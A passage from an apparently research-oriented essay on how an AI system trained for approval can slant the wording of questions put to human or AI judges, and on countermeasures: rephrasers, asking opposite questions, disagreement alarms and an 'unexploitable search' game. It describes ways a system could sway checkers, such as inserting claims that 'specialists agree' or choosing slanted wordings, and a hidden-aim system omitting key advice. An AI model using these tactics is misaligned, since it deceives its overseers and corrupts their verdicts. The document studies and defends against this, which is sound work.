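where *b* is the push of the wording the system submitted, *d* is the rephraser's usual slant, and *e* is an extra push that depends on how the rephraser happens to handle that submission. The usual slant *d* is the same for every submission, so a developer can measure it and correct for it, as with a template. But if *e* has a standard deviation of τ and the system learns which submissions turn out well, its gain is

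√(*c*²*s*² + τ²) × *m*(*k*)

When *c* is 0.25 and τ is 0.1, the system gets 61% approval instead of 55%. When τ is 0.2, it gets 70%, and the rephraser provides no benefit. Training can lead the system to such submissions without any planning on its part, as it can with wordings that judges see directly.

A good rephraser would therefore turn all equivalent submissions into the same question, which would make both *c* and τ zero. A developer can test for this by submitting a hundred equivalent wordings and counting how many different questions the rephraser produces. The developer needs to repeat the test during training, with submissions from the system being trained, because those are most likely to exploit a gap in the rephraser.

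### Whether language models are neutral enough

Nobody appears to have tested a rephraser between an AI system and human judges, but Wikipedia editors do a similar task when they rewrite sentences that break the site's neutrality rule. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three models could tell biased sentences from the editors' corrected versions. The best combination of model and instructions was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing the models Wikipedia's rules made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 tended to call neutral sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium tended to call biased ones neutral.

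GPT-4 did better at rewriting than the models did at detection. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but it also made many other changes and added more words than it took out. People who compared the two versions considered GPT-4's more neutral about 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 would be a good rephraser, since people's impressions of bias poorly predicted the effect of referendum questions. Human rephrasers may not be much better. In an earlier experiment that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, people found the biased word in a Wikipedia sentence only 37% of the time.

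These models are long out of date. For newer ones, the best evidence comes from experiments that use them as judges. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. They asked similar pairs of opposite questions about whether an answer was truthful, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a response gave concrete help with a forbidden goal. A model contradicts itself if it gives the same answer to both questions in a pair.

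| Model | Contradicts itself | Share of "yes" answers above or below 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |

Some contradictions happen by chance, so Hwang and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini each question three times in identical wording. Its answers differed in only 0.8% of cases. Changes in wording therefore account for most of its 5.7% contradiction rate.

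The wording shift is twice the figure in the last column, because a model that leans towards "yes" accepts more under one question and rejects more under its opposite. For GPT-5, the shift is about 3 points, far less than the 16 to 21 points in Rugg's experiment on people. But GPT-5's figure is an average over tasks on which the model leaned in different directions, and most of these tasks have a right answer, unlike questions about whether a speech should be allowed.

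When asked whether a response gave concrete help with making a game that glorifies violence against civilians, GPT-5 answered yes and listed the design elements. When asked whether the same response avoided giving concrete help, it also answered yes, explaining that the description was too generic. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so reading only one would not have revealed the contradiction. A developer who uses a model to check whether two questions mean the same thing should therefore also ask it whether they differ in meaning.

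The system's submission can also influence a checker directly. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that telling an AI judge that a problem was present changed its verdicts far more than asking it to check for the problem. The effect was largest when the claim seemed to come from an expert. A system could exploit this by adding a remark such as "specialists agree that these two questions are equivalent", so a developer would have to remove such remarks before the checker read the submission.

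### Separating the verdict from the word "yes"

A yes/no answer reflects both a verdict and a preference for a particular word or answer position. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these by asking ten models about twenty moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million requests. Some versions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Huang also reversed the order of the answers and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The results are on a scale from −1 to +1, where 1 is the strongest possible pull.

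Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off had the largest apparent bias, at −0.91. Of this, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards whichever answer came last. With neutral labels, it had no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on yes/no questions, at −0.08. But with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving of the action or opposing it. A pull towards the word "no" probably cancelled this out in the yes/no version. A developer who compared only yes/no questions would have rated Luna among the best of the ten models, and might not have expected its verdicts to change with different labels.

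More reasoning reduced the largest biases but didn't remove every kind, and Claude Opus 5 had only small ones at its maximum setting. The models contradicted themselves most on dilemmas where they were nearly undecided and hardly at all where they had a firm view. A model's bias therefore depends on its settings, the answer format and the difficulty of the case, so no single correction would work for all its verdicts.

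Huang's remedy was to let models state their decision in their own words and have a separate model record it. About 97.5% of the statements contained a clear decision. Two recording models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of statements and disagreed only on whether the rest contained a decision. Human judges could also answer in their own words. A reviewer who writes "decent, but I'd want the drop-outs in there" doesn't have to choose between "yes" and "no", although the question may still have influenced what they looked for.

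Neither Hwang and colleagues nor Huang shows how well these models would rephrase questions, because a model that leans towards "no" as a judge could still write a balanced question. Their results are a stronger argument against testing rewrites on simulated judges. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neutral two-option questions with versions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that models leaned towards "no" in the agreement versions. People more often lean towards "yes", so a rephraser tuned on simulated judges might correct a slant in the wrong direction.

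### Programs that check survey questions

Survey researchers have had question-checking software for decades, but most of it checks for confusing wording rather than slant. *QUAID* (Graesser, Wiemer-Hastings and colleagues, 2000) compared one such program with language experts on 505 US Census Bureau questions. The program looked for unfamiliar technical terms, vague terms, ambiguous noun phrases, complicated grammar and questions that overload the memory, but a question can avoid all five problems and still favour one answer.

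In *DP*, Wiemer-Hastings, Wiemer-Hastings and colleagues extended the program to look for presuppositions, using rules that react to words such as "why", "how often" and "your". Given "How old is your child?", the program warns that the question presupposes a child. The improved version found at least 90% of the questions in which three human raters all saw a presupposition, but it also flagged about half of the others. The raters agreed with one another on only 56% to 67% of questions. The rules would probably miss "Have the authors corrected the error in the second paragraph?", because they treat "have" at the start of a question as a sign that there is no presupposition.

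The Survey Quality Predictor, or SQP, estimates how well a question measures an opinion. *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions* (Felderer, Repke and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest version, which was trained on 6,218 survey questions in up to 28 languages. A user enters features such as the topic, the number of answer options, the number of words and whether the question mentions both sides. The program predicts how much of the variation in answers comes from people's opinions and how much from random error or the way the question is asked. Because it works "without semantic understanding", it could flag that "Do you favour the ban?" mentions only one side, but would hardly distinguish "allow" from "forbid", or "welfare" from "assistance to the poor". Its definition of quality also misses slant that raises everybody's answer by the same amount, because the differences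 between people stay the same.

Language models can comment on a question's meaning as well as its form. In *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, Metheney and Yehle (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for up to five reasons people might interpret each of 262 survey questions differently. They sorted the replies into 11 kinds of problem and compared them with Metheney's own expert assessment. The models and Metheney agreed about 80% of the time on whether a question had a given problem. In about 15% of cases only the model flagged a problem, and in about 5% only Metheney did. GPT-4 was 15 percentage points more likely than GPT-3.5 to flag a question as leading.

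Those proportions suit a first filter, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a missed problem may do much more harm. They would be less acceptable in a rephraser that rewrites every question it flags, since each unnecessary rewrite could change the meaning. The models date from 2023 and were compared with only one expert, so current models may do considerably better or worse against a larger panel.

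### Asking in both directions

A developer can also reduce the effect of wording by asking opposite questions and averaging the verdicts. Suppose that a share *t* of reviewers would pass a summary if nobody had a tendency to say "yes", and that acquiescence adds *a* to the share who say "yes" to any question. When the question is whether the summary is acceptable, the pass rate is *t* + *a*. When the question is whether it has serious faults, the share who say "yes" is (1 − *t*) + *a*, so the pass rate is *t* − *a*. The average is

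[(*t* + *a*) + (*t* − *a*)] / 2 = *t*

In the invented example with pass rates of 70% and 55%, the average is 62.5%, and *a* is half the difference, or 7.5 points. The developer doesn't need to know *a* beforehand, and *a* can differ from one summary to the next.

The effects of the two wordings cancel only if they are equal and opposite. Suppose there is no acquiescence, but 10 of every 100 reviewers would fail the summary and yet avoid saying it has "faults" because the word seems harsh. The pass rates are then *t* and *t* + 10, and their average is 5 points too high. Averaging is also slightly off when judges lean strongly one way. If a neutral question would get 10% approval and the two wordings shift reviewers' scores up and down by 0.4, the pass rates are 19% and 5%, which average to 12%.

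Asking in both directions takes no extra judge time if each reviewer gets only one wording, chosen at random. With 100 reviewers, the average of the two halves has about the same margin of error as asking everyone a single question. Measuring the wording shift itself takes many more reviewers. A developer would need about 320 to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 70% and 55%, and about 4,900 for a gap of 4 points. Those reviewers can be spread over many summaries, as long as the wording has a similar effect on each.

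Random order does the same for answer options. If coming first gives an option an extra 2 points, putting it first for half of the judges and last for the other half cancels the advantage. *MillStone* (2025) applies this to language models with pairs of neutral questions that differ only in the order of the two positions. Random order works even when nobody knows which place has the advantage. This matters because Huang found that some models favour the first answer and others the last.

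The developer can use more than two wordings, but the result depends heavily on who supplies them. If the system submits its four best wordings out of 100, average approval on the evenly split question is 66%, only slightly below the 69% it gets with its best one. If the developer instead picks three of the four at random, the average falls to 55%, which would still usually win a majority vote on a large panel. The system's advantage disappears completely only if the protocol picks every wording without regard to the verdict.

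Averaging over wordings also doesn't help with a single approval. When one user decides whether an agent may run a command, choosing randomly between two wordings stops the system from picking the favourable one, but the user still sees a slanted question.

### Disagreement as an alarm

For a single approval, the protocol could ask the same judge both versions of the question and withhold the verdict if the answers conflict. Suppose that 60% of judges would approve an action under the first wording and 40% under the second, and that nobody would approve only under the second. Then 40% approve under both, 40% refuse under both and 20% contradict themselves. The agent may act only if the judge approves both times, and a more careful reviewer decides when the answers conflict. The system then gains nothing by wording its question favourably, provided that the protocol writes the other version.

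The same person has to judge every wording. If two people each see one wording of a question that splits people evenly, they will disagree half the time even if the wording has no effect. If one wording gets 60% approval and the other gets 40%, they will disagree 52% of the time, which is too small an increase to be a useful warning.

People also contradict themselves when the wording doesn't change, as 23% did on average in the surveys that Jenke and King analysed. An alarm that goes off when two wordings get different answers will therefore often be triggered for reasons unrelated to wording. For comparison, a developer needs to know how often the answer changes when the same wording is repeated, like the 0.8% that Hwang and colleagues measured for GPT-5-mini. The gap between that rate and the rate for two wordings shows how much the wording contributes, but not which contradictions it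 caused. Not knowing which ones matters little for an approval, since a judge who contradicts themselves by chance hasn't given a clear answer either.

Sometimes both answers are right, as with the summary that has no serious faults but is too clumsy to use. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) makes the same point about paraphrases in tests of language models. Asking the reviewer to explain the contradiction would resolve many such cases and show the developer that the questions weren't equivalent.

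The opposite problem occurs when a judge remembers their last answer and repeats the verdict to look consistent. The alarm then doesn't go off, even if the first wording determined both answers. Felderer and colleagues list memory among the drawbacks of repeating questions in surveys, along with longer interviews, fatigue and careless answers. Survey researchers often avoid these drawbacks by giving each version to different people, which works for averages but not for this alarm, because it compares answers from the same person. The developer could instead leave a long gap between the questions, but the judge would then have to read the summary again.

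The table shows the reviewer time required under invented but plausible assumptions: reading a summary and answering a question takes five minutes, answering a second question straight afterwards takes half a minute, a careful review takes 20 minutes, and one reviewer in five contradicts themselves.

| Arrangement | Minutes per verdict | Minutes with careful review of contradictions |
|---|---|---|
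| One wording for everyone | 5 | – |
| One of two opposite wordings, at random | 5 | – |
| Both wordings, one straight after the other | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Both wordings, with a gap and a second reading | 10 | 14 |

Most of the extra time in the third row goes on careful reviews, so the total time depends on how often judges contradict themselves. If chance contradictions raised the share from 20% to 35%, that arrangement would take 12.5 minutes. A company that checks thousands of outputs a day might use it only for a sample, or for actions that would be hard to undo. Users of a programming agent would probably not tolerate two questions for every command, and those who approve by reflex might start to answer both questions by reflex too.

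The developer also has to decide how to score a withheld verdict in training. If the system loses a point for a refusal but not for a withheld verdict, it gains by confusing judges who would otherwise refuse. Counting a withheld verdict as a refusal removes that incentive, but the system then loses points when an honest question happens to be difficult.

### Choices that a task leaves open

Rephrasing and averaging both remove a choice that the task left to the system. *Unexploitable search*, a post from UK AISI, treats such choices as a general problem. Many tasks have many equally good solutions, and a system with a hidden aim can pick the ones that serve that aim. For example, a system that advises on which experiments to run could always give sound advice but never mention what the researchers have overlooked. The reward can't prevent this if it scores these solutions equally.

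The post proposes a game that would force the system to choose unpredictably. One player, Bob, secretly decides which outputs count as bad. The other player, Alice, then produces an output. Alice wins if her output isn't bad. If it is, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and isn't bad.

Suppose a question has four equally good wordings. If Alice always uses the same one, Bob can put it on his list, answer with another, and win every time. Bob does best to pick one wording at random and list the other three. Alice then can't do better than choosing at random among all four, which wins a quarter of the time. With unlimited computing power, this is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Alice therefore chooses evenly among all high-scoring outputs, so a hidden aim can't influence which one she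 picks.

Wording looks like a choice of this kind, since equivalent wordings express the same question equally well. Choosing at random would also remove the optimiser's gain. But the game works only if the score doesn't depend on the verdict. If the system is rewarded when the judge says "yes", the high-scoring wordings are the persuasive ones, and Alice would choose at random among those. A developer would have to score questions on something else, such as clarity and faithfulness to the facts, and keep the reward for approval from influencing the choice of wording.

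If the list of wordings is short, a developer could draw one at random without a game. The game is meant for sets too large to write down. Bob might define his lists with short descriptions, such as "questions that mention the main result first", so that the players ignore differences that don't matter. Nobody knows yet whether the equilibrium holds when both players have limited computing power, and the post includes no experiment.

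The post's guarantee is also modest. It assumes that every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar score, and concludes that at least half of Alice's outputs will be good. One commenter objected that a system that would otherwise always behave well might then have to behave badly half the time. Someone replied that harmful outputs are probably rare among the good solutions, so a random choice would seldom pick one. That reply is less convincing for questions, because it may be hard to find any wording with no slant. An honest system that always used the most balanced question would have to use slanted ones too. The slants might cancel out over many verdicts, but a user who approves a single command sees only one of them.

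The same commenter preferred to penalise a system for departing from what a person would have written. The reply was that this requires people as capable as the system, who may not exist for advanced research. People who can word a question as well as the system are much easier to find. A developer could show people the situations in which an agent needs an answer, have them write the question with no stake in the result, and train the agent to stay close to their phrasing. People's usual questions have their own slants, but a developer could measure the average slant and correct for it, as with a template.
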